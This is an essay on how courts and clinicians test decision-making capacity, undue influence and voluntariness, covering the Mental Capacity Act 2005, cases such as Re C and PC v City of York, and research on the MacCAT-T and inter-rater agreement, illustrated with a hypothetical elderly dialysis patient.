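# How Courts and Clinicians Tell a Person's Own Choice from Compulsion, and Which of Their Tests AI Systems Could Use

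## What has to be decided, and the three kinds of test

Courts and doctors ordinarily treat an adult's decision as her own and let it stand, whether she is signing a contract, making a will, giving away her house or refusing an operation. But illness may have left her unable to decide, or another person may have pushed her into asking for something she does not want. Judges and clinicians use three kinds of test to distinguish such cases from an authentic choice, meaning one that expresses the person's own will or values. They assess decision-making capacity, apply the doctrine of undue influence, and require that consent be voluntary. AI assistants now face the same problem, because people ask them to move money, write letters and cancel appointments.

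In a hypothetical case, Margaret is an 84-year-old widow whose kidneys have failed, and dialysis three times a week keeps her alive. Paul, her paid carer, has lived in her house for two years. One week she tells her bank that she wants to give Paul her savings, tells her doctor that she wants to stop dialysis, and asks the AI assistant on her tablet to draft a letter to each. She is clear and polite each time. An assistant with a policy of deference would write the letters, because deference means acting on what a person wants, as inferred from what she says and does.

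Margaret may mean what she says. People do leave money to those who look after them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes a long-term dialysis patient, with no prospect of a transplant, who accepts death as the only way out of a life she finds unbearable. Most patients choose otherwise, but her choice makes sense. Margaret's choice might make sense too, but it might also have gone wrong in any of three ways.

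The patient may be unable to decide whether to have dialysis. Suppose she has dementia, agrees with the doctor that she will die without dialysis, and then talks about the holiday she will take once she is done with the hospital.

Or she may understand everything, but Paul has worn her down. He has brought up the money every evening for months, and she gives in for the sake of peace. In a case about a will, an English judge drew the line at pressure that overpowers "the volition without convincing the judgment" (quoted in Craigie, 2021, *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*).

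She may instead have weighed things up and be yielding to a threat or an improper offer. Perhaps Paul has told her that he will leave her without food over the weekend unless she signs, or has promised her the extra sleeping tablets that her doctor refuses to prescribe. Her reasoning may be faultless, and signing could even be sensible given the threat or offer.

### Who applies each test, and when

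Clinicians assess capacity before anyone acts on the decision. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs this assessment. A doctor who takes reasonable steps to find out whether Margaret can decide, and who reasonably believes that she cannot and that a treatment is in her best interests, is no more liable for giving it than if she had consented. If the question of her capacity reaches a court, the judge decides it on the balance of probabilities. If she is found to lack capacity, somebody else makes the decision and, under the Act, must make it in her best interests. In the United States, the decision usually passes to a relative.

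According to Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* guidance, a carer or family member can assess capacity for day-to-day decisions, while a health or social care professional normally assesses it for consent to treatment or a move into a care home. Paul could therefore assess Margaret's capacity for many of her daily decisions. If she lacks capacity, the decision-maker must take into account the views of people who care for her, among others, where consulting them is practicable and appropriate.

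Undue influence is mainly a matter for judges, who usually see a case late because someone has to complain first. That might be Margaret herself, if she falls out with Paul, or a daughter who opens the bank statements after the funeral. By then the judge may have to reconstruct conversations from years earlier, after one of the two speakers has died. If the judge finds that Paul's influence was undue, the remedy is to set the gift aside and return the money to Margaret or her estate.

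That remedy works for money but cannot help a patient who has already died for want of dialysis, so in medical cases the question has to be asked sooner. In *Re T*, which Craigie discusses, a pregnant woman refused blood products after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The daughter had renounced that faith. She later became unconscious, and the courts had to decide whether her refusal still counted. The judge at the first hearing accepted that the mother had influenced her but did not think the influence was undue; the Court of Appeal found ample evidence that it was. The judges treated her mental capacity and her mother's influence as separate questions, so a patient can pass a capacity assessment and still not have made the decision herself. Some English judges have since combined the two questions.

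Voluntariness is a question for the doctor or researcher who is asking for consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many health professionals use a four-part checklist: the patient has capacity, has received the relevant information, has understood it, and chooses voluntarily. Most writing on voluntariness concerns what other people do to the patient through force, threats or undue inducement. If consent fails on any item, it is invalid and the doctor cannot rely on it. But unlike a finding of incapacity, a finding that Paul has threatened Margaret does not by itself transfer her decision to someone else. She can still decide, so the obvious response is to remove the threat and ask her again.

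The same facts may support two of the findings or all three. A threat is one way of overbearing somebody's will, for example, and dementia makes it easier for Paul to do so. It still matters which finding an assessor makes, because the remedies differ so much. An assessor who treats a frightened woman as incapable takes away her right to decide and may leave the person she fears in the house.

### Two errors, and a presumption

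An assessor can make two kinds of mistake. One is to override a free choice. If Margaret is tired of dialysis and fond of Paul, strangers keep her on dialysis and keep her savings from him against her wishes. The other is to honour a compelled choice, in which case she dies when she did not want to and Paul has her savings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of capacity, treats both as moral failures, because the first deprives a person of the power to direct her own life and the second fails to protect someone who could not protect herself.

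With the same evidence, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A doctor who applies a strict test before accepting Margaret's refusal will catch more confused patients but also overrule more who know their own minds. Some ethicists conclude that the standard should vary with the stakes, so that a patient might be competent to accept a safe, life-saving treatment but not to refuse it. Critics find this odd, since an ability does not shrink because more depends on it. The encyclopedia's example is a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, whether failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school. That seems right about the ability, but defenders of the varying standard can agree. Their argument is about how much risk of error to tolerate, and a one-in-ten chance of failure is more acceptable when only breakfast is at stake.

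Legislators have settled part of the balance for the assessor. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, everyone must assume that an adult has capacity until someone establishes that she lacks it. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed, or merely because her decision is unwise. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, anyone with the necessary ability has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions". So anyone who wants to stop Margaret must prove that she lacks capacity, and if the evidence is inconclusive, her wish stands.

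One reason for starting there is consistency. Adults make foolish and self-harming choices every day without anyone's permission, and it would be strange to hold them to a higher standard once they become patients. Theorists of capacity therefore reject any account on which most ordinary adults would fail most of the time. Another reason is that doctors used to infer incapacity merely from a patient's refusal of what they recommended, and the modern law of consent developed in reaction to that habit. There is also a political argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) connects autonomy, in its basic sense of being able to govern oneself, with legal responsibility and equal political standing. If most adults did not count as governing themselves, it would be hard to justify holding them to their contracts or counting their votes.

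The presumption resolves doubtful cases in favour of the expressed wish, and some of those wishes will be compelled. For gifts and contracts, English judges partly reverse it. Where one person has ascendancy over another and the transaction "calls for an explanation", they presume undue influence, and the person who gained has to show that he did not abuse his position. An assessor cannot find that Margaret lacks capacity merely because giving away all her savings is rash, but a judge may require Paul to account for the gift because ordinary affection or gratitude does not easily explain its size.

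### What would make the choice her own

So far "her own" has gone unexplained. Philosophers have offered many explanations, and two of them bear directly on Margaret.

Under the first kind of test, a choice is authentic if the person, on reflection, endorses the desire behind it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known version in 1971, and course notes from Pomona College set out its steps. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire moves her to act. When she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. His example is an addict who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that craving. When the craving wins, Frankfurt thinks the addict can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him. On this view, if Margaret gives Paul the money out of a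 need to please him, and wishes that need did not run her life, the gift is not authentic. It would be authentic if she were content to be moved by the need. Gerald Dworkin, also a philosopher, held a similar view of autonomy but later relaxed it. By 1988, he required only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

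It is not obvious why the second-order desire should have more authority than the first-order one. If Paul has worked on Margaret for two years, her contentment may be his doing as much as the gift is. Checking her contentment against a third-order attitude raises the same question about that attitude, and there is no natural place to stop. Frankfurt later tried to end the regress by appealing to satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards the motive. That may well end the regress, but it does not help in Margaret's case, because a thoroughly manipulated person can be perfectly satisfied.

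John Christman instead considers how the desire came about. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he points out that hypnosis does not prevent anyone from doing what she wants; it makes her want something else. Brainwashers could also give a person a whole set of desires that fit together well, so harmony among her desires is weak evidence that she is autonomous. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman proposes. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection is also minimally rational and free of self-deception. Suppose Paul has been hiding letters from Margaret's daughter and telling Margaret that her family has forgotten her, and she is now quite happy to leave him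 everything. If she would have resisted on seeing how he produced that wish, then on Christman's account she is not autonomous with respect to it, even if she warmly endorses it today. If instead her affection grew out of two years of real kindness, and she would have watched it grow without objection, her wish to leave him everything meets Christman's test.

Christman's account seems to get closer to what is troubling about Paul, but it is nearly useless as a procedure. Margaret's doctor cannot replay two years of her life and watch for resistance. Endorsement is no easier to establish, because the doctor would have to ask her, and Paul may have coached her answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories of autonomy are too abstract to guide assessment and often so demanding that they would disqualify far too many decisions. Clinicians built their notion of capacity largely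 without these theories, and the encyclopedia leaves open whether a competent decision is an autonomous one. *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy* (Walker, 2014) goes further, arguing that the notion medical ethicists commonly use is inadequate and that the adequate notions do not settle which particular choices a doctor must respect.

In practice, assessors mostly look for signs of interference rather than trying to find a true self. They ask whether Margaret can explain what will happen if she stops dialysis, whether her request came suddenly after an afternoon alone with Paul, and whether anyone has threatened her. If they find no such signs, they accept her wish without having shown that it reflects her deepest values. This protects people who change. A woman who learns something from her illness and comes to see her life differently at 84 should not have to prove that her new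 priorities match her old ones. But assessors also miss some compelled choices this way, especially when the influence was slow and pleasant and left no trace.

The English statute requires the people applying it to look for a person's own values only after an assessor has found that the person lacks capacity. If Margaret lacks capacity, whoever decides for her must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, so far as anyone can reasonably discover them.

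## Testing whether a person can make the decision

If an assessor finds that Margaret lacks capacity, she can no longer make the decision herself, so the method of assessment matters. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the Supreme Court's leading judgment on the English test, Lord Stephens describes three approaches that law reformers considered before Parliament passed the Act. Under the outcome approach, a person lacks capacity if her decision conflicts with the assessor's values or with conventional wisdom. Under the status approach, her age, address or diagnosis determines whether she has capacity. Under the functional approach, which Parliament broadly adopted, the assessor looks at whether she can make this particular decision and how she makes it.

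Section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out the presumption of capacity, the duty to help, the protection for unwise decisions and the best-interests rule. It also requires anyone acting for a person without capacity to consider first whether they could achieve the same purpose in a way that restricts her less. Under section 2, nobody can establish incapacity merely from a person's age or appearance, or from a condition that might lead others to unjustified assumptions. Margaret's age of 84 would therefore not be enough, and nor would a diagnosis of dementia.

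### The English assessment, step by step

The assessor starts by defining the decision, because a person may be able to make one decision but not another. Margaret has at least two to make: whether to stop dialysis and whether to give Paul her savings.

How a court words the decision can change whether it finds a person able to make it. JB was an autistic man who wanted sexual relations with women, and expert witnesses thought he might assault them. If the decision was whether to consent to sex, he arguably needed to understand only what he himself was agreeing to. The Court of Appeal redefined it as whether to engage in sex, and the Supreme Court agreed, so JB also had to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must consent throughout.

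Next, the assessor works out what information the person needs. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, this includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding. Lord Stephens held that this includes consequences for other people. To decide about dialysis, Margaret would need to know roughly what the machine does, that she will die without it, and what the doctors could do to keep her comfortable.

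She would not need to know much more than that. In *A Local Authority v JB*, JB's barrister objected that the law of sexual consent was too complicated for JB, and pointed to judges' guidance listing eight ways of proving that consent was absent. Lord Stephens replied that people of full capacity do not go through that sort of analysis before having sex, so JB need not either. An assessor who expects a disabled person to foresee more consequences than other people do, or to weigh them more carefully, interferes with that person's autonomy.

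The next step is to help the person make the decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give as examples a comfortable setting and an expert who can help the person express her views. Simple language and pictures may be enough. For Margaret, an obvious step would be to talk to her when she is least tired and Paul is out of the house. The law requires this help, and someone who challenges her capacity loses the challenge if they cannot show that all practicable steps were tried.

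After that, the assessor asks whether she can do four things:

- understand the relevant information;
- retain it, if only for a short time;
- use or weigh it in making the decision;
- communicate the decision by any means, including sign language.

If she fails at any one of them, she is unable to decide. The assessor has to judge whether she can decide at the time the decision is needed, which is difficult when her condition fluctuates or the decision lies in the future. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report October 2025* (2025) describes a "near-continuous stream" of cases in which judges struggle with this.

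In *Presumption of capacity*, Karim and Hurst discuss a May 2025 judgment in which Mrs Justice Theis held that people who refuse to be assessed are still presumed to have capacity. Strong views and uncooperative behaviour are not evidence of incapacity, and she gave little weight to experts who had only read the case papers.

### Why the question about impairment comes last

An assessor who concludes that Margaret cannot make the decision must then determine whether this is because of an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of her mind or brain. If the inability has some other cause, she does not lack capacity under the Act.

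Many professionals learned to do this in the opposite order. The Code of Practice, official guidance that they must take into account, makes the impairment "stage 1" and the functional test "stage 2", according to *Dangerous Liaisons*, a study of expert evidence in capacity cases. The Court of Appeal explained what is wrong with that order in *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013), which 39 Essex Chambers summarises. PC, a woman with a learning disability, had married NC while he was serving 13 years in prison for serious sexual offences. She believed that his previous wives had framed him. As his release approached, the local authority asked a court to decide whether she had the capacity to choose to live with him.

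The trial judge held that she did not, because he thought she could not understand or weigh the risk and that this "significantly relates" to her disability. On appeal, Lord Justice McFarlane said that this link was too weak, since the statute requires the inability to be "because of" the impairment. A judge who first finds an impairment and then looks for an inability is liable to assume the connection between them. PC could make nearly every other decision, including the decision to marry, and the trial judge had not explained why her disability would prevent only this one. Lord Justice Lewison added that if she was able to promise to live with her husband, she must have been able to decide to keep the promise. The court allowed the appeal and left her free to go back to him.

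Nobody disputed that NC would be dangerous to live with. But McFarlane pointed out that many women live with men whom professionals regard as predatory, and the court has no power to rescue them if they have capacity. Requiring a causal link prevents a learning disability from becoming a reason to take away a freedom that other women have, even when using that freedom would be a terrible mistake.

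According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A true tangle*, Mrs Justice Parker thought McFarlane had stressed the link between the impairment and the inability to decide without changing the order of the test, and that it was enough for the impairment to be one effective cause among others. In 2021 Lord Stephens settled that courts should first ask whether the person is unable to make the decision, and then whether the impairment is the cause.

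Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* reports that the government has never revised the 2007 Code. The government consulted on a new draft in 2022 but did not take it forward. In October 2025, it announced another consultation, on the planned scheme for authorising care that deprives people of their liberty, and said the responses would inform a final Code. The scope and timetable were still unclear. Where the Code and the case law conflict, professionals should follow the case law.

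The law is less settled on how much of the inability must result from the impairment. In *Nottinghamshire County Council v JW & Anor*, Rogers (2026) considered a 57-year-old woman with an IQ of 79, whose husband he had previously found to be controlling. A psychologist testified that she could decide where to live and what care to have if living with her husband was not one of the options, but he thought she could not make decisions that involved her husband.

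Judge Rogers found that she could make all of them. He added that the case would have failed on cause anyway. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity as a social construct, and the problem of untangling the spider's web* quotes him as saying that "the only variable" between the decisions she could supposedly make and those she could not was the husband. He also doubted that her intellectual difficulties counted as an impairment, because treating an IQ at the 8th percentile as one could bring roughly one person in twelve within the court's jurisdiction. His decision did not depend on these remarks, and the commentary calls the law on people with a mild impairment and a controlling partner "very unsettled".

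The causal link matters for Margaret because a capacity assessment is unlikely to protect her if her mind is sound and Paul has worn her down. In an earlier appeal in the JW case, Mr Justice Poole said that being a victim of coercion is unlikely to count as an impairment of the mind or brain.

### The American four abilities

In the United States, the standard account of capacity lists four abilities. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set it out in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), and clinicians use it mainly for decisions about treatment. A doctor could ask Margaret questions like those below.

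| Ability | Sample question | Nearest part of the English test |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding: grasping the relevant facts | "Can you tell me in your own words what dialysis does, and what happens to people who stop?" | Understand; retain |
| Appreciation: recognising that the facts apply to one's own situation | "What do you think will happen to you if you stop?" | None of its own |
| Reasoning: comparing the options and their consequences | "What makes stopping better for you than carrying on?" | Use or weigh |
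| Expressing a choice | "What have you decided?" | Communicate |

A person can understand the facts without appreciating them. Margaret would be doing this if she agreed that she would die without dialysis and then described the holiday she would take afterwards.

Doctors test appreciation in different ways. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a systematic review of the available instruments, found that some check whether the patient acknowledges her illness and the possible treatments, while others check whether she can anticipate the consequences of her decision. Several do both. A patient who insists that her kidneys are fine, but can accurately describe what would happen if they were not, could easily fail the first kind of test and pass the second.

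The American list also has no separate ability to retain information; a patient who forgets what the doctor said a minute ago will do badly on understanding. It has no general requirement that an impairment cause the inability, but its definition of appreciation includes something similar. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* quotes Grisso and Appelbaum, who say that people fail this part of the test if they do not accept the relevance of their disorder or its treatment "because of cognitive deficits or emotional states". A patient who doubts her prognosis because another doctor gave her a better one would not fail on that definition.

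The largest difference is that the English list omits appreciation. According to *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021), the Act's drafters deliberately left the word out because they expected it to cause complications. Northern Ireland's later Act, passed in 2016, requires a person to be able to appreciate the relevance of the information as well as use or weigh it (*Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016*).

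### What judges mean by "use or weigh"

English judges brought appreciation back in anyway. Kane and colleagues collected every published judgment they could find, up to September 2018, in which the Court of Protection, or the Court of Appeal hearing an appeal from it, gave reasons for a finding about capacity. There were 131. They extracted 1,416 passages of reasoning and sorted them into nine kinds of ability:

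- grasping information or concepts;
- imagining things that are not present, or thinking abstractly;
- remembering;
- appreciating;
- valuing or caring about what is at stake;
- thinking the decision through without acting on impulse;
- reasoning;
- giving coherent reasons;
- expressing a stable preference.

To check the scheme, two of the researchers sorted a sample separately. Their agreement gave a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. That is respectable for sorting untidy legal prose into nine categories.

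Appreciation came up most often, in 41% of all passages. Of the passages that judges or experts tied to "use or weigh", 45% concerned appreciation, 32% reasoning, 11% imagination and 8% the ability to value or care. But appreciation also accounted for 42% of the passages tied to "understand", almost as many as grasping information (43%). One woman, for example, believed that "screen things" had put a tumour in her body to make doctors think she needed an operation. Her problem could naturally be described either as not understanding her illness or as being unable to use what the doctors had told her.

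In 42% of passages, no part of the statutory test was explicitly linked. Perhaps the link seemed too obvious to state, but a patient who wants to know which ability she lacked, or what help might restore it, would often not find out from the judgment. Kane and colleagues advise assessors never to write merely that someone "fails to use or weigh", but to name the particular difficulty and give evidence for it.

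An assessor could most easily slip back into judging the outcome when testing the ability to value or care. The researchers distinguish a person who cannot care about a relevant fact, perhaps because apathy or fear overwhelms her, from one who has considered it and gives it no weight. One judge praised a patient of the second kind for placing her prognosis within "her own values and outlook". The distinction makes sense, but both patients may give the same answer when a doctor asks about the risk of dying. It is even harder to draw when the illness may have changed the patient's values, as in anorexia.

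Religion causes a related problem. *Faith, ethics and Section 63 of the Mental Health Act 1983* describes the case of RC, whose faith forbade blood transfusions. Strictly speaking, a person with an absolute rule does not weigh anything, since no medical benefit could outweigh the rule. The judge said that courts must apply this part of the test "very cautiously and carefully" when religious beliefs are involved, and found that RC had full capacity. That was surely sensible, but it means a refusal to weigh is sometimes acceptable. It is not clear why an equally firm secular conviction should count for less.

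Published cases tend to be hard and serious, and in 95 of the 131 the judge found that the person lacked capacity for the decisions in question, so the sample may look quite different from a ward doctor's caseload. The researchers began with a tenth category, vulnerability to influence from other people, but dropped it because its relationship to the law of undue influence was complicated. Judges had evidently used such vulnerability as a reason for finding incapacity, but the published figures don't show how often.

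### One refusal under both tests

*Re C* shows how much can depend on how an assessor describes a patient. *The Right to Choose* (1994) reports that C, a 68-year-old man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia, had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, when he developed gangrene in his foot in September 1993. A surgeon thought he would soon die unless his leg was amputated below the knee, and put his chance of survival with milder treatment at 15% at best. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one".

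He did agree to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and it worked. The hospital would not promise never to amputate in future, so C asked the High Court for an injunction to prevent it. His own psychiatrist said he was incapable of deciding. An outside psychiatrist said C's illness had reduced his capacity, but not enough to take the decision away from him. The surgeon was not troubled by C's refusal. He had known many patients refuse to lose a limb, and amputation carried its own 15% risk of death.

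*Patient can refuse treatment* (The Independent, 1993) reports that Mr Justice Thorpe divided decision-making into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to arrive at a choice. He decided that C passed and granted the injunction. The first and third stages resemble parts of the test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which does not include belief.

An assessor applying the Act to C's decision about whether to have his leg amputated would find that he plainly understood the proposal, remembered it and communicated his answer. It is harder to tell whether he could "use or weigh" the information. The outside psychiatrist, whose evidence the judge preferred, thought that C did not really believe the information and could not evaluate it. C might well fail on that description, but he would pass on the judge's, which was that he believed the information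 "in his own way" and had reached a clear choice.

Even if he failed, the assessor would have to establish the cause. The outside psychiatrist could not say whether C's disbelief that he might soon die came from schizophrenia, ordinary conviction or both. Whoever alleges incapacity must prove that it results from the impairment, so that uncertainty would count in C's favour.

On the American list, C does well on understanding and on expressing a choice. His reasoning is brief, but he has compared two outcomes and ranked them. Appreciation is the doubtful ability. C had delusions of persecution, but there was no evidence that they made him blame the staff treating him for his bad foot. By the surgeon's estimate, he was also too optimistic about surviving, but he did survive, partly because he consented to the smaller operation. A doctor who had treated his optimism as a failure of appreciation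 would have been relying on a prediction that did not come true.

Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Unwanted amputation and its likely aftermath* (2020) describes Mr Smith, who, like C, had severe paranoid schizophrenia and a blackened foot. Unlike C, he had a delusion about the matter he had to decide. He believed that a former neighbour was causing his symptoms with a gadget, so he saw no medical problem for an amputation to solve. An American assessor would say that he lacked appreciation, and an English one would say that he could not understand the relevant information.

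Later judges have kept to this distinction. *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, a survey of case law, quotes a 2014 judgment about a woman who did not accept that she had schizophrenia. The judge saw "no necessary correlation" between not accepting the diagnosis and being unable to decide about surgery, and found that she could decide whether to have her leg amputated.

### Should a riskier choice require more capacity?

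Thorpe discounted the evidence of C's own psychiatrist because he thought her belief that C would soon die had affected her view of his capacity. Nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the immediate danger. C's chances of survival should affect a judgment of his capacity if the test is a sliding scale, which requires more capacity when the risk is greater, but not if capacity depends only on how he thinks.

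The ethicist James Drane proposed such a scale in the 1980s. For a safe and plainly beneficial treatment, a patient need only be aware of her situation and go along with the doctor's proposal. If the treatment is riskier or its benefit less certain, she must understand the options. If she makes a dangerous choice that most people would find irrational, such as refusing a simple life-saving treatment, she must appreciate what she is doing and be able to give reasons for it. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock similarly argued that an assessor has to balance a patient's interest in deciding for herself against her welfare, and that the right balance depends on how much harm her choice is likely to do.

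Lord Donaldson took a similar view in *Re T*, the blood transfusion case. *The Right to Choose* quotes him as saying that the question is whether the patient's capacity had fallen below the level needed for a refusal of that importance. According to *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability*, Appelbaum also thinks the test should be stricter when the likely consequences are more serious.

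If a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, she seems to have the right to decide only when she agrees with her doctor. If she needs to understand dialysis to refuse it, she presumably needs to understand it to accept it. Critics also suspect that this kind of test brings back the outcome approach, because the doctor's opinion of the choice determines how hard the test is.

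Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry. They reply that accepting and refusing have different consequences, and that a finding of competence settles who gets to decide as well as describing what the patient can do. Suppose a doctor thinks that honouring a refusal Margaret was unable to make is nine times worse than overriding one she was able to make. To minimise expected harm, the doctor should override her refusal once the chance that she is incapable exceeds one in ten. If she agrees to dialysis, honouring a confused "yes" does little damage, so the doctor might let it stand even if she is probably incapable.

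The calculation works, but it changes only how sure the doctor needs to be. That suggests a compromise in which everyone needs the same abilities, but the assessor checks more carefully when more is at stake, perhaps by returning another day or asking for a second opinion. This seems to keep most of the appeal of the sliding scale without anyone having to say that Margaret is competent to say yes but not to say no.

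It also fits the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* better. The Act's standard of proof stays the same whatever the stakes, so an English judge may not override Margaret's decision because of a one-in-ten chance that she lacks capacity. Risk instead affects the information she has to understand. *A Local Authority v JB* quotes the Code of Practice, which says it is "even more important" that a person understands the relevant information when the consequences could be grave. But that information includes the consequences of deciding either way, so on the wording of the Act Margaret needs to understand the same things to accept dialysis as to refuse it. In practice, doctors are much less likely to ask for an assessment when the patient agrees with them.

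Doctors also do not always apply a stricter standard when the stakes are highest. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide for people with an intellectual disability* examined nine Dutch cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that the standard did not appear to be high. In one case, the physician stated that the patient did not have all four abilities but still considered her competent to choose to die.

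## Measuring capacity and how far assessors agree

If one doctor would find Margaret able to refuse dialysis and another would not, her right to decide depends on which doctor assesses her. Researchers have designed structured interviews to make assessors more consistent. *Assessment of decisional capacity* reports 23 of them for treatment decisions, including six that have appeared since 2018. The best known is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T, which Grisso and Appelbaum built around their four abilities.

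### The MacCAT-T interview

The doctor first reads Margaret's notes and writes down what Margaret needs to know about her illness, the recommended treatment and the alternatives. The interview takes 15 to 20 minutes, and *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* sets out its order. The doctor explains the facts and checks whether Margaret understands them and thinks they apply to her. The doctor then explores how she is thinking the decision through, and finally asks what she has chosen.

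Each answer scores 2 points if it is adequate, 1 if it is partly adequate and 0 if it is inadequate. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the score range for each ability.

| Ability | What the patient has to show | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | She grasps what the illness is, what the treatment involves, and its benefits and risks | 0–6 |
| Appreciation | She accepts that she has the illness and that the treatment might help her | 0–4 |
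| Reasoning | She can name consequences, compare options, foresee effects on her daily life, and reach a choice that follows from what she has said | 0–8 |
| Expressing a choice | She states a clear choice | 0–2 |

Patients can disagree with the doctor and still score well on appreciation. The guidelines call for a lower score when a patient rejects the diagnosis because of a delusion, but not when the patient's belief has a reasonable basis in their culture or religion. Scoring is less lenient for a patient who blames psychotic symptoms on stress at work, although that could be an ordinary disagreement about causes.

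The appreciation scale has only two questions, so it can also miss problems. Suppose Margaret agrees that her kidneys have failed and that dialysis helps, but then describes the holiday she will take after stopping it. She might still get all 4 points for appreciation. The doctor would have to notice the problem during the reasoning questions, when asking how stopping would affect her daily life.

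The designers deliberately set no pass mark and no total score. A total would be misleading. For example, a patient who believes that her doctors invented her illness could score zero for appreciation and full marks for everything else. She would have 16 points out of 20, but she may well be unable to decide.

In *The MacCAT-T*, Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997) tried the interview on 40 people recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness that also disturbs mood, and on 40 matched people in the community who had no mental illness. The patients did significantly worse on understanding and reasoning, and poor scores were associated with symptoms such as disorganised thinking, hallucinations and disorientation. But many patients did as well as the comparison group, so the diagnosis alone is poor evidence that somebody cannot decide.

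To check the scoring, two research assistants and one of the authors each rated 20 of the patients and 20 of the community group. They compared their ratings using intraclass correlations, which estimate the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the people rated rather than between the raters, up to a maximum of 1. *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*, a set of summary sheets, lists correlations of 0.99 for understanding, 0.97 for expressing a choice, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation.

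Those figures are very high, but the raters were scoring the same interviews, so the figures suggest that trained people can mark a given answer the same way. Two doctors who interviewed Margaret separately might still get different answers from her, or might give her the same marks but disagree about whether those marks were good enough.

### Agreement beyond chance

For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers usually report kappa, because simple percentages can flatter the assessors. Suppose two doctors assess the same 100 patients, with these results:

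| | Doctor B: has capacity | Doctor B: lacks capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: has capacity | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Doctor A: lacks capacity | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The doctors agree about 80 patients. But each of them finds 80% of patients capable, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. They would both say "has capacity" for 64% of patients (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "lacks capacity" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), which makes 68% by chance. Kappa is the agreement they achieved above chance, divided by the most they could have achieved above chance:

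kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

If each doctor had found half the patients incapable and they had still agreed on 80 patients, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.60. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of patients as well as the skill of the assessors, so comparing kappas from different studies is risky.

In *Assessment of Capacity to Consent to Treatment* (2007), Moye, Karel and colleagues tested an interview they had designed, the ACCT, on 20 patients with dementia, 20 with schizophrenia and 19 healthy people. They also obtained clinicians' verdicts on some of the patients. The ACCT result matched the verdict of the patient's primary care clinician 82% of the time and an expert's verdict 75% of the time, yet kappa was lower for the primary care clinicians (0.44) than for the experts (0.50). These figures imply that chance would have produced about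 68% agreement with the primary care clinicians and 50% with the experts.

### Doctors judging the same patients

In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease*, Marson, McInturff and colleagues (1997) filmed 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people answering a standard set of questions about consent. Five doctors experienced in assessing dementia patients watched the films separately, without knowing who had the disease, and decided whether each person was competent.

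The five doctors agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people but only 56% of the time about the patients. Kappa for the patients was 0.14, which was not significantly different from chance. Seven of the ten pairs of doctors disagreed significantly. Since all five had watched the same people give the same answers, the disagreement must have come from how they judged what they saw.

This was a small study of patients who are hard to judge. But Moye and colleagues also cite a study in which 176 clinicians rated written case descriptions, and kappa was only 0.31.

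Marson, Earnst and colleagues (2000), in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, then gave five doctors five explicit legal standards, which included stating a choice, appreciating its consequences, giving rational reasons for it and understanding the situation. The doctors watched films of 21 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy older people answering questions about two imaginary cases, a tumour and a heart condition. For each film, the doctors gave a separate verdict under each standard before giving their own overall verdict.

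The doctors agreed on the overall verdict about the patients 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. Kappa was 0.57 for understanding and 0.39 for giving rational reasons. They agreed least often about appreciation (67%) and most often about whether the patient had stated a choice (84%). But their agreement about stating a choice was not significantly better than chance, probably because nearly every patient can do it.

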